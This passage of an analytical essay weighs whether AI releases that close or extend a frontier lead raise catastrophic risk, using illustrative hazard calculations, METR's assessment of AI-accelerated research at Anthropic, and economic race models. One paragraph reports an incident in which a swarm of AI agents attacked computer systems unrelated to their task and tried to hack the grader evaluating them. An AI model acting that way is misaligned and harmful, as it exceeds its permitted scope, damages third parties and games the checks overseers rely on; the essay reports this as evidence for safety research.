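One commenter replied that OpenAI might react to users' perceptions. Many users now believed that Claude was better than ChatGPT, and the commenter doubted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would let that belief last. Because how much testing a model needs is partly a matter of judgement, Altman could decide that less testing was enough. On this view, a release that only matches the frontier can make a competitor hurry as much as one that passes it, if customers think it is ahead.

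Events did not support the prediction about GPT-5. OpenAI released it in August 2025, 17 months after Claude 3, which doesn't look like a rush. The critics can point to the April update and GPT-4o, which both came soon after Claude 3 and restored OpenAI's position. But OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, so the timing is at least as likely to have been a response to Google. The same sequence would also have occurred if OpenAI had planned both releases months earlier.

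The evidence on alignment research is more troubling for the defenders. The forum post had argued that OpenAI was unlikely to have taken resources from its alignment teams, because the public would have heard. But within three months, in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its team studying how to align future, much more capable systems, after the team's two leaders left. No public evidence connects that decision to Claude 3, and the conflicts behind it began earlier.

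Defenders also argued that a safety-minded company at the frontier sets an example. Anthropic said in its announcement that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Other companies did adopt safety policies like Anthropic's, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But OpenAI published its policy before Claude 3 was released, when Anthropic's best public model was clearly weaker than GPT-4. Anthropic could apparently influence its main rival while behind it, so this argument supports staying close to the frontier more than passing it.

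### Do equal competitors divide investment?

The most original defence of the release came in a forum post, *Anthropic AI made the right call*. The post argued that if OpenAI alone has the best version of a world-changing technology, it can charge high prices in a huge market, so investors will give it a great deal of money. If several companies have comparable products, investors don't know which will win and expect competition to keep profits down. The post compared a world in which OpenAI receives X billion dollars with one in which OpenAI and Anthropic receive X/3 billion each. On this argument, a gap-closing release would slow the frontier by reducing the leader's funding.

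The example assumes that total investment in the two companies falls by a third, to 2X/3, but the argument can work with a weaker assumption. If two equal companies split the total, each gets less than the monopolist's X as long as the total is below 2X. With three equal companies, the total could almost triple before each had as much as the monopolist. So competition can leave the leader poorer even when it draws more money into the industry. But the industry would then have more to spend on chips and research, and its companies learn from each other, so the frontier might not slow down.

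The effect of a follower's fundraising also depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. A participant in the main Claude 3 thread doubted that Anthropic's fundraising had made it meaningfully harder for OpenAI to raise capital. Another, who had defended the idea of diverting money, agreed that most of Anthropic's funding would not have gone to OpenAI. Venture capital would probably have gone to some other AI start-up, and Google's money to its own projects. Taking money from Google might still slow one leading developer, but taking it from a weak start-up would speed up frontier development, because Anthropic was better placed to use it there.

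Both companies kept raising large sums. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and announced a $40 billion round the following March. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025. These sums don't refute the argument, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have raised as a monopolist, but they are evidence against the idea that competitors divide a fixed pool of money. Funding may have grown because a second company matching GPT-4 showed investors that the technology was reproducible and that the market had room for more than one winner. The claim about pricing power has held up better, since an incumbent's share of revenue tends to fall when a comparable model appears.

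*Anthropic AI made the right call* addresses one objection, that more companies at the same level would make an agreement to stop development harder to reach. It dismisses this because no such agreement was in prospect and any pause would have to come from governments. Critics replied in the comments that the post had skipped their main complaint, that Anthropic had misled people about its plans. Neither side said much about the objection about an agreement to stop, which turned out to matter more two years later.

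### Anthropic in late 2026

Anthropic no longer follows anything like the policy that Gwern described. It releases models that lead the public rankings, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, the company indicated that it would not pause alone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, it said that any slowdown would have to be coordinated worldwide so that the "least cautious" developers would not get a chance to catch up. Quartz (2026) reports a related argument from Anthropic, that a pause by one company would change who leads the field without giving the world the wider deliberation it needs.

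Anthropic has also tried to limit what rivals gain from its releases. Fable's safeguards stop it from helping to develop frontier language models. Anthropic says it wants to avoid accelerating the field, while critics suspect it wants to avoid helping competitors. These safeguards could do both, and an outsider can't tell from the product which motive came first.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for pacing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman supported a voluntary slowdown and that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government. It also reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had just left the industry, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". The defence of Claude 3 had set aside an agreement among leading developers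 as unrealistic, but two of them were now publicly proposing one. Each additional company that reaches the frontier would also have to agree.

This position is close to what one critic demanded in 2024. In *Anthropic Announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, the critic argued that even if Anthropic was right to stay in the race, it should ask governments to enforce a worldwide pause and seek an agreement with other companies, and that it could do both while still competing. Anthropic now competes while calling for slower progress, but not for a halt.

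When Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, it gave up customers and publicity immediately, whatever OpenAI did. A slowdown that depends on rivals joining requires Anthropic to give up little until they join. Such a slowdown may be the only kind that works, if Anthropic is right that a less careful developer would take its place. But it gives outsiders less evidence of the company's intentions than holding back the first Claude did.

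## The harm of dangerous capabilities arriving earlier

The critics of Claude 3 and the developers now calling for pacing share an argument about time. It has four steps:

1. A frontier-pushing release makes later, dangerous capabilities arrive sooner than they otherwise would.
2. Safety research and public preparation advance with the calendar, so both are less complete when the danger arrives.
3. Progress does not slow down afterwards and give the lost months back.
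4. The risk of catastrophe therefore rises.

An example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that the probability of catastrophe is 20%, which means a cumulative hazard H of 0.223. Suppose also that each month of safety work before the dangerous capability arrives cuts all the hazard ahead by about 5%. Both inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. If a release makes the capability arrive three months sooner, the world misses three of those cuts:

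H = 0.223 × e^(3 × 0.05) = 0.223 × e^0.15 = 0.259

The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−0.259), or 22.8%. If progress later slows enough to recover two of the three months, only one month of work is lost. H is then 0.223 × e^0.05, or 0.235, and the probability is 20.9%. In this range, each month of work permanently lost adds about 0.9 percentage points to the probability.

The result depends heavily on how much safety work achieves. Losing three months of it adds half a percentage point to the total risk if each month cuts the hazard by 1%, and six points if each month cuts it by 10%. Someone who thinks current safety research achieves very little therefore has less reason to mind losing a few months of it, even if they think the total risk is high.

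### What a release adds to the training behind it

If a developer would have trained a model even without releasing it, the only speedup to count as an effect of the release is how much the release itself accelerates AI development. That acceleration could come from customers' money, new investment, what rivals learn from the model, or other people's use of it in AI research.

Revenue from customers pays for more chips, and it is growing quickly. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has grown at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. But serving customers also uses chips that researchers could have used. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that Anthropic describes its computing power as "a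 single, fungible pool". So a popular release may slow a company's research at first and speed it up only when the revenue has bought more chips.

The effect of new investment is harder to estimate. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* is a 2023 forum discussion of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. One participant guessed that ChatGPT had attracted about $10 billion in extra AI investment, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion that year. Another replied that 2–5% more investment might make artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most tasks, arrive one or two weeks earlier. This participant estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks in total, which would add 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points in the example above.

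The first participant thought that this money would go towards AGI more directly than most AI investment, and so would count for three to five times as much. That would raise the estimate from one or two weeks to between three and ten. The participant also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a far larger difference by starting a race. These are rough guesses, but even ten weeks is less than the three months in the example. ChatGPT largely drew attention to abilities that people would probably have noticed through GPT-4 within four months.

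A release can also help other developers' research, by showing that a method works, as o1 did, or by giving their engineers a better coding tool. The company that built the model can use it in its own research without releasing it. *When AI builds itself* charts how much code Anthropic's staff write and marks the date they got Claude Mythos Preview separately from the date of its release. By the second quarter of 2026, code per engineer had risen eightfold, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

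### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on progress inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

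Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

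METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. The public cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which implies that information about a model can speed up rivals even if the model stays private.

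The acceleration is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. That reading is much harder to defend when the data include unreleased models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, faster and faster.) METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

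If an unreleased model can speed up work on its successor, dangerous capabilities can arrive early without any release. At double the old pace, a capability that was twelve months away arrives in six. If safety work does not speed up too, losing those six months raises the probability in the example from 20% to 26%. That 6-point increase is far larger than the 0.8-point increase from losing four weeks, the top of the second participant's range for ChatGPT. The effects of releasing models and using them internally overlap, though, because sales of released models help pay for the chips that unreleased ones use.

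The acceleration may also keep building. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that simply extending a compounding trend would lead to superintelligence within a year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, which is roughly a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. A few days before she wrote, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

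Anthropic has since limited its internal use of AI. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, Parekh reports. Amodei proposes a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Neither measure directly delays a release, but both affect the process that METR measured.

### Does safety work keep to the calendar?

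The example counts every month of safety work as equally useful, but Amodei disagrees. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so trying to make them safe was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do fail in ways worth studying. For example, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating them.

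If he is right, the months that matter most are those between the first model worth studying and the first one that could cause a catastrophe. A release that brings both models forward by three months doesn't change that interval, but one that brings forward only the dangerous model by three months shortens it by that much. METR's finding is also worrying on this view, because doubling the pace halves the interval.

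Safety researchers can study a strong model that is not for sale. Anthropic did this with the first Claude in 2022, and it has now committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. A general release does reveal failures that appear only when millions of people use a model. But researchers' need for strong models is mainly a reason to build them and give researchers access, and a much weaker reason to sell them. Giving researchers a better model also does not make legislatures and hospitals prepare faster.

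AI may also speed up safety research. If it sped up safety and capability research equally, faster progress would not reduce the amount of safety work done before dangerous capabilities arrive. However, Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Many safety questions, such as whether a model is hiding its intentions, have no answer that a computer can easily check, so capability research may gain more. A participant in the RLHF discussion added that AI that helps safety researchers will also help reckless developers.

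People also disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even with AI's help. The example's rate of 5% a month is consistent with both views. Twelve extra months of safety work would cut the probability from 20% to 11.5%, and 24 months would cut it to 6.5%. Reaching 1% would take 62 months, or just over five years.

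### Do the lost months come back?

According to the overhang argument, delaying AI development makes later progress faster. Factories continue to make chips while developers pause training, so computing power accumulates and capabilities jump when training resumes. If available computing power doubles every six months, a developer that resumes after a year can immediately train with four times as much. Without the pause, it might have built an intermediate model after six months, and researchers could have found that model's faults before the larger one arrived.

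One reply is that the chips may not pile up. Developers buy them with revenue and investment, which both depend partly on progress, so a long pause could reduce orders. Developers could also put the chips to other uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes moving computing power from capability research to customers and safety work. It estimates that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by about a year.

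This doesn't remove the overhang completely. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, so if the limit ended suddenly, the company could more than triple its research computing at once. How a slowdown ends therefore matters a great deal. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position, and contrasts this with pacing, where developers or governments keep adjusting the speed.

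The overhang argument also applies much more to delaying training than to delaying a release. A company that withholds a finished model can still use all its chips. But the public falls further behind in knowing what AI can do, and may catch up suddenly when a later model is released, as happened with ChatGPT. Fast progress can create overhangs too. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that the leading companies would benefit from pacing because it would give them time to reduce the overhangs that advancing models have caused.

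Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that some early progress slows later progress. If companies spend billions on larger models but only millions on agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks), easy improvements to agents will remain, and developers will find them quickly once spending rises. Finding them early leaves less room for a sudden jump in capabilities when models are more dangerous.

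Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by a day in this way would give back half a day later, and he considered anything from zero to nine tenths of a day reasonable. He also guessed that a day with very powerful AI systems available is worth about twice as much for safety as a day in 2023, because researchers can study real failures and governments respond to what AI can already do. If a release costs m months, later progress gives back a share c of them, and each later month is worth v earlier ones, the effective loss is m(1 − cv). For three months, with the example's other inputs:

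| Share given back (c) | Value of a later month (v) | Effective loss in months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 3 | 22.8% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 21.4% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 20.0% |
| 0.9 | 2 | −2.4 | 18.0% |

Under Christiano's central guesses, the gain and the loss cancel out. He did not treat this as a reason to speed up AI deliberately, and he limited the argument to neglected areas. If every kind of progress came a day earlier, powerful AI would also come a day earlier, so the half day saved in a neglected area must be offset elsewhere. He thought that in heavily funded areas, an early gain probably brings later progress forward even more.

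That limit matters more now than it did in 2023. Agents already write much of the code at leading companies, so they are hardly neglected. If developers were using up the easy improvements, METR should also have seen diminishing returns, but Mowshowitz reports that it found no strong sign of them at Anthropic. The evidence isn't decisive, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, but it suggests that a frontier-pushing release in 2026 restores less than half of the time it takes away.

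*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, takes the opposite view from Christiano. It argues that progress looks exponential for long periods, so a small push early on has large effects later. The gap in ability between the world with the push and the world without it does grow. But if the push moves an exponential curve one month earlier, the curve reaches every later level exactly one month earlier, however steep it becomes. The argument is therefore a good reason to think that the lost month is never regained, but not that the loss of time grows. It would grow only if the push also raised the rate of growth.

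A head start can shrink as computing power grows. Suppose a release saves developers one month of research at today's capacity. If more chips double that capacity over the next year, developers could then do the same research in two weeks, so the release would bring later models forward by only two weeks.

### Risk from a level and risk from a step

The example leaves out the danger of waiting. Gan distinguishes two kinds of risk. "State risk" builds up for as long as a system of a given capability is in use, because people may misuse it or it may act against its developers' intentions. "Step risk" comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself, whether progress is fast or slow. Delaying the next step by three months adds three months of state risk at the present level. The delay does not directly change the step risk, but it gives safety researchers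 more time to reduce it.

Delay lowers the total risk only if safety work removes more hazard than present systems add during the wait. In the example, a month of safety work removes about 5% of the 0.223 hazard ahead, or 0.011, so delay helps if the present systems' hazard is below about 1.1% a month. If that hazard is 0.5%, waiting three months adds 0.015 and removes 0.031, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 20% to 18.7%. If it is 2%, the same wait adds 0.060 and still removes 0.031, and the probability rises to 22.3%.

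The state risk from existing systems appears to have been low in mid-2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, though it thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. But state risk rises with capability. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet. Waiting is therefore much safer before systems reach that level than after.

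Present conditions may also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to AI. Gan cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological progress can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is itself risky. For instance, if better AI could help stop a pandemic, delaying it would leave people without that protection for longer.

The overhang argument also assumes that the risk from a step in capability grows faster than the size of the step. If risk is only proportional to size, one large step is no more dangerous than two steps half its size. If doubling the step quadruples the risk, for example, the large step is twice as dangerous as the two small ones together. Faster-than-proportional growth is plausible, because people can correct mistakes after the first small step, but nobody has measured how risk changes with step size.

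### Early public warning

An early release can also reduce risk by showing people what is coming. Christiano thought developers and governments take too few precautions when they underestimate AI. He made what he called a wild guess that sharing information about existing systems does five to ten times as much good as any resulting acceleration does harm. A critic in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model* agreed about sharing information but rejected Christiano's further claim that better agents were good for safety. Christiano expected agents to work in steps that people could read and check, while the critic expected developers to train them end to end by rewarding results. The spread of reasoning models and the incident with the swarm so far support the critic's view.

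The closer a danger is, the more a warning must achieve to make up for lost time. Suppose a dangerous capability is twelve months away and a release brings it forward by three. Nine months of safety work and public preparation must then do what twelve would have done. If each month would have cut the risk by 5 percentage points, twelve months would have cut it by 60, so each of the remaining nine must cut it by about 6.7. The warning therefore has to make the work about a third more productive. If the capability is three years away, losing three months requires an improvement of only about 9%. ChatGPT's release is easier to defend as a warning than a similar release today because the danger was further away then.

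People don't always need a release to be warned about a system's abilities, either. METR's assessment, which drew on models Anthropic had not released, led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, according to Mowshowitz. Using a system shows people its abilities more vividly than a report can, though, and a release can give many people that experience quickly. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Restricted access, as with Claude Mythos Preview, lets some outsiders see a system's abilities for themselves without making the system available to everyone.

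Another warning may also achieve less in late 2026 than ChatGPT did. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence already calls for steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Leicht argues that the main obstacle to pacing is that nobody has worked out what it would mean in practice or how to enforce it. A more impressive model might make governments more willing to act, but it would leave them less time to find a method that works.

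## Why a closer follower may make the leader less careful: the theory

A single developer with no rivals could still bring a dangerous capability forward too soon, but racing harm requires at least two developers because it comes from how one reacts to the other. The usual account is that a long lead gives the leader time to work on safety, and that losing the lead takes this time away. Only some of the mathematical models built by economists and philosophers support this account. In those models, a narrower gap makes the leader take more risk, while in others it makes no difference or even makes the leader more willing to slow down. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what the leader gains by moving further ahead and how it expects the follower to respond.

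### One race, one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

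A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. (Here Δ is the lead itself and not a change in something.) If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth just under s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s. So the runner-up will not undercut the leader as long as

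s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e).

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

With e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.1, which makes winning worth 0.1. Losing is also worth 0.1 (0.5 × 0.2), so the runner-up has no reason to cut its safety that far. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the leader's safety halves to 0.25.

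| Lead Δ | Leader's safety, e = 0.8 | Chance of disaster | Leader's safety, e = 0.4 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 87.5% | 0.25 | 75% |

The runner-up never wins in this model. It makes the race dangerous only because it would gamble if the leader were more careful.

Halving the enmity makes up for halving the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this to study a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner must donate half, and both developers value the donations as highly as their own profits, losing hurts half as much. An enmity (e) of 0.8 then falls to 0.4, and a lead of 0.2 allows the same safety as a lead of 0.4 did before the pledge.

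The model measures capability and safety on the same scale, so the effect of a lead depends on how long it is compared with the time that precautions take. If full precautions delay a developer by six months, a three-month lead is 0.5 on that scale, and the leader's safety is 0.63 when e is 0.8. If they delay it by two years, the same lead is only 0.125, and safety falls to 0.16. On this reasoning, a gap-closing release does more harm when the necessary safety work is slow.

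The chances of disaster in the table are very high, partly because Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team with no precautions is certain to cause one. Suppose such a team caused a disaster only 10% of the time. With e = 0.8, the runner-up would rather drop every precaution than lose, so the leader could keep only as much safety as its lead allows (s = Δ). Halving the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 would still raise the chance of disaster, but from 6% to 8%, an increase of 2 percentage points instead of 25.

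Once teams know each other's capabilities, only the leader's distance from the runner-up affects the danger. A third team that catches up with the runner-up would add none, as with lab C's move from 80 to 94 in the earlier example. But having more teams makes a close race more likely. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, the average lead is 0.27 with two teams and 0.13 with five. With e = 0.8, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

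A release also reveals information about capability, which can raise the risk. With two teams and the same parameter values, the chance of disaster is 67% if everyone knows every team's capability, compared with 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A gap-closing release could therefore do harm both by narrowing the gap and by showing the leader how narrow it is.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the second effect can go either way. Countries compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. On balance, races were less risky when capabilities were public than when each side knew only its own, except in very decisive races, where a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. The race in Armstrong and colleagues'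 model is fully decisive, since the highest score always wins. Competition between AI companies has so far been much less decisive, with several developers selling similar models at once.

The model ignores when dangerous AI arrives. Each team chooses its level of safety once, and a win this year counts the same as a win in ten years. If a leader doubles its lead by releasing a better AI system, the formula counts the extra safety that the longer lead allows, but not the harm from dangerous AI arriving sooner. A comparison of the two kinds of release that uses this formula therefore leaves out the main argument against frontier-pushing releases.

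### When the leader decides to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that unfolds over time. Two firms start at the same level and advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The hazard depends only on the level of the more advanced firm, and it disappears when both have stopped. A disaster ends all profits for both. So a follower's progress, however close it brings the follower to the leader, affects the danger only if it changes the leader's decision about when to stop.

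A firm whose rival has already stopped can raise all its future profits by some percentage if it advances for another month, but it also risks losing them entirely. If the gain is 3% a month and the risk is 2%, the firm should continue. It should stop once the gain no longer exceeds the risk.

If both firms are still advancing and each can see immediately when the other stops, the same rule limits how far they go. Neither passes the point where a firm would stop if its rival were frozen at the same level, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and prefer to stop too.

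Whether a closer rival changes the stopping point depends on how the firms earn their profits. Suppose that profit is proportional to market share, and that share follows the logit formula, a standard way to model how buyers choose between products:

share = e^(κx₁) / (e^(κx₁) + e^(κx₂)).

Here x₁ is the firm's own level, x₂ its rival's, and κ measures how strongly customers respond to a difference in quality. The percentage gain in share from advancing is the slope of the logarithm of the share, which equals κ(1 − share). Two tied firms each have half the market, so each gains 0.5κ by advancing. A leader with 90% of the market gains only 0.1κ, because it has few customers left to win.

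The tied firm will therefore accept a hazard five times as high. If the hazard doubles with every six months of progress, a fivefold rise corresponds to about 14 more months of development.

The hazards that the firms accept can be very large. Suppose a six-month lead is enough to win 90% of the market, which makes κ about 0.37 a month. A tied firm would then accept a hazard of up to 18% a month to get ahead, while the leader with 90% would accept up to 3.7%. The leader is more careful than a tied firm, but most people would still find both hazards unacceptable, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

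The difference shrinks if better technology also enlarges the market. The percentage gain is then b + κ(1 − share), where b is the market's growth as the firm advances. With b = 0.3 and κ = 1, two of the values Fudenberg and Koh use in their charts, the gain is 0.8 for tied firms and 0.4 for a leader with 90% of the market. A close rival therefore doubles the acceptable hazard, compared with a fivefold increase when b = 0.

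It can also vanish altogether. Suppose a rival's progress cuts the leader's profits by the same percentage whatever the leader does, as in the formula

profit = e^(αx₁ − βx₂).

The percentage gain from advancing is now α, which no longer depends on the rival's level x₂. Suppose the leader earns $10 billion a year and a month of progress would add 2%, or $200 million. If a closer rival halves the leader's profits to $5 billion, the same month adds $100 million, which is still 2%. The leader has half as much to gain, but a disaster would also cost it half as much, so it stops at the same point as before.

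Another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples falls in between. Two firms choose how much to produce, and better technology lowers their costs. With a constant hazard, a firm whose rival makes no progress stops advancing its technology at a level of 0.51, while two firms that stay tied stop at 0.59 at most. Close competition in that market therefore pushes the technology at most 15% further.

So to show racing harm, one would need evidence that the leader gains proportionally more from its next improvement when a rival is close. Evidence that a follower's release hurts the leader isn't enough, because both the market-share formula and the exponential one predict a loss like the one described earlier, where incumbents tend to lose about a quarter of their share of revenue when a comparable model appears. A larger proportional gain seems plausible for AI, because many customers can switch models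 easily and the best model attracts them, but nobody has measured it.

Who the follower is can matter as much as how close it comes. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped, and that suspect the rival might never stop. In an example with a high hazard and an average delay of two time units, both firms race until disaster if each puts the chance that the other is rational below about 9%. Above about 17%, a firm is willing to stop first if it expects a rational rival to follow. Between those figures, the firms might stop together or race forever. These percentages apply only to the example, but the result suggests that a release that closes a given gap could be worse if it comes from a developer nobody expects to stop than if it comes from one with a record of restraint.

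Two of the model's assumptions make followers look less dangerous. First, it assumes that a second firm near the frontier adds no risk of its own. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that it might add nearly as much as the leader. It could do so if its model were misused or stolen, for example. Second, it assumes that the danger ends when development stops. If the danger persists, a firm already has less to lose by continuing, and its decision depends on how fast the hazard is growing. A severe hazard that was no longer growing would then not stop the race.

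### Letting the follower catch up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, allows the firms to slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only while the best model is ahead of safety research, and the hazard does not fall as that distance grows. Profits follow the exponential formula above, so a closer rival does not change the percentage gain from advancing. The gap between the firms still matters because the leader has to judge what the follower will do if the leader slows down.

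Two patterns of behaviour can be equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by departing from the pattern alone. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always develop at top speed. In the pacing equilibrium, a follower develops at top speed until it has caught up. The leader meanwhile keeps level with safety research, or pauses if it is already ahead, though from some starting points it races first. Once the follower has caught up, both firms advance only as fast as safety research does, unless they are already too far ahead of it.

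Which patterns are possible depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a permanent race just as unattractive as the actual, changing one:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level with safety research cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

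The cutoffs reflect how much profit growth a firm loses by slowing down. A firm that slows from speed 1 to speed g while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − g)α. If both slow down, each also avoids some of the damage from the other's progress, so the net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, a firm loses 1 by slowing alone and 0.5 if both slow. An effective hazard of 0.9 falls between these values, so both firms would be better off slowing together, but neither wants to slow alone.

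A leader that advances only as fast as safety research does will lose its lead. The hazard depends only on how advanced the leader is, so the follower can catch up without adding to it and has every reason to do so. The leader may accept this because a disaster would end its own profits too, and because the follower has a reason to hold back once it has caught up.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with these values and a discount rate of 3, so the firms strongly prefer early profits. The leader starts at 0.20, level with safety research, and the follower at 0.10. If the leader slows to half speed, the follower catches up after 0.2 time units. If both then race, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down would lower its payoff by 1.5%, so the leader races.

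If the leader expects the follower to join it in pacing, the calculation comes out the other way. The leader keeps its initial rate of profit while it waits, and from then on has the value of pacing together, which is 0.4. Discounting the wait gives

(1 − e^(−0.6))/3 + 0.4e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.370,

or 7% more than racing. The leader's action and the initial gap are the same in both cases, and only the follower's expected response differs.

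A longer lead makes this slowdown less attractive. If the leader were 0.30 ahead instead of 0.10, the follower would take three times as long to catch up, and slowing down at the start would be worth slightly less than racing even if the follower were certain to cooperate. The break-even lead is about 0.29. In this example, a gap-closing release could therefore make the leader more willing to slow down, the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' result. The results differ because the leader here can do well as one of two equal firms, whereas in their model it benefits only if it keeps winning.

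Faster safety research also favours pacing. If the hazard is constant at 0.9 whenever the best model is ahead of safety research, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves the two cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. But the model treats the speed of safety research as outside the leader's control, so a worried leader can hurry but cannot take money or staff away from safety. The model therefore covers only part of the harm from racing.

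Hidden models make pacing harder to sustain. If rivals see a firm's progress only after a lag L, the firm can build a secret lead of L(1 − g). Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is low, can survive any lag if it is high, and in between survives only if the lag is short enough. With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing survives lags of up to about 0.61 time units, which would give the cheating firm a secret lead of about 0.30.

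Keeping a strong model private doesn't change the public gap, but it prevents rivals from telling whether the leader is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR's staff, could shorten the lag without a release.

### Followers that give up and followers that gamble

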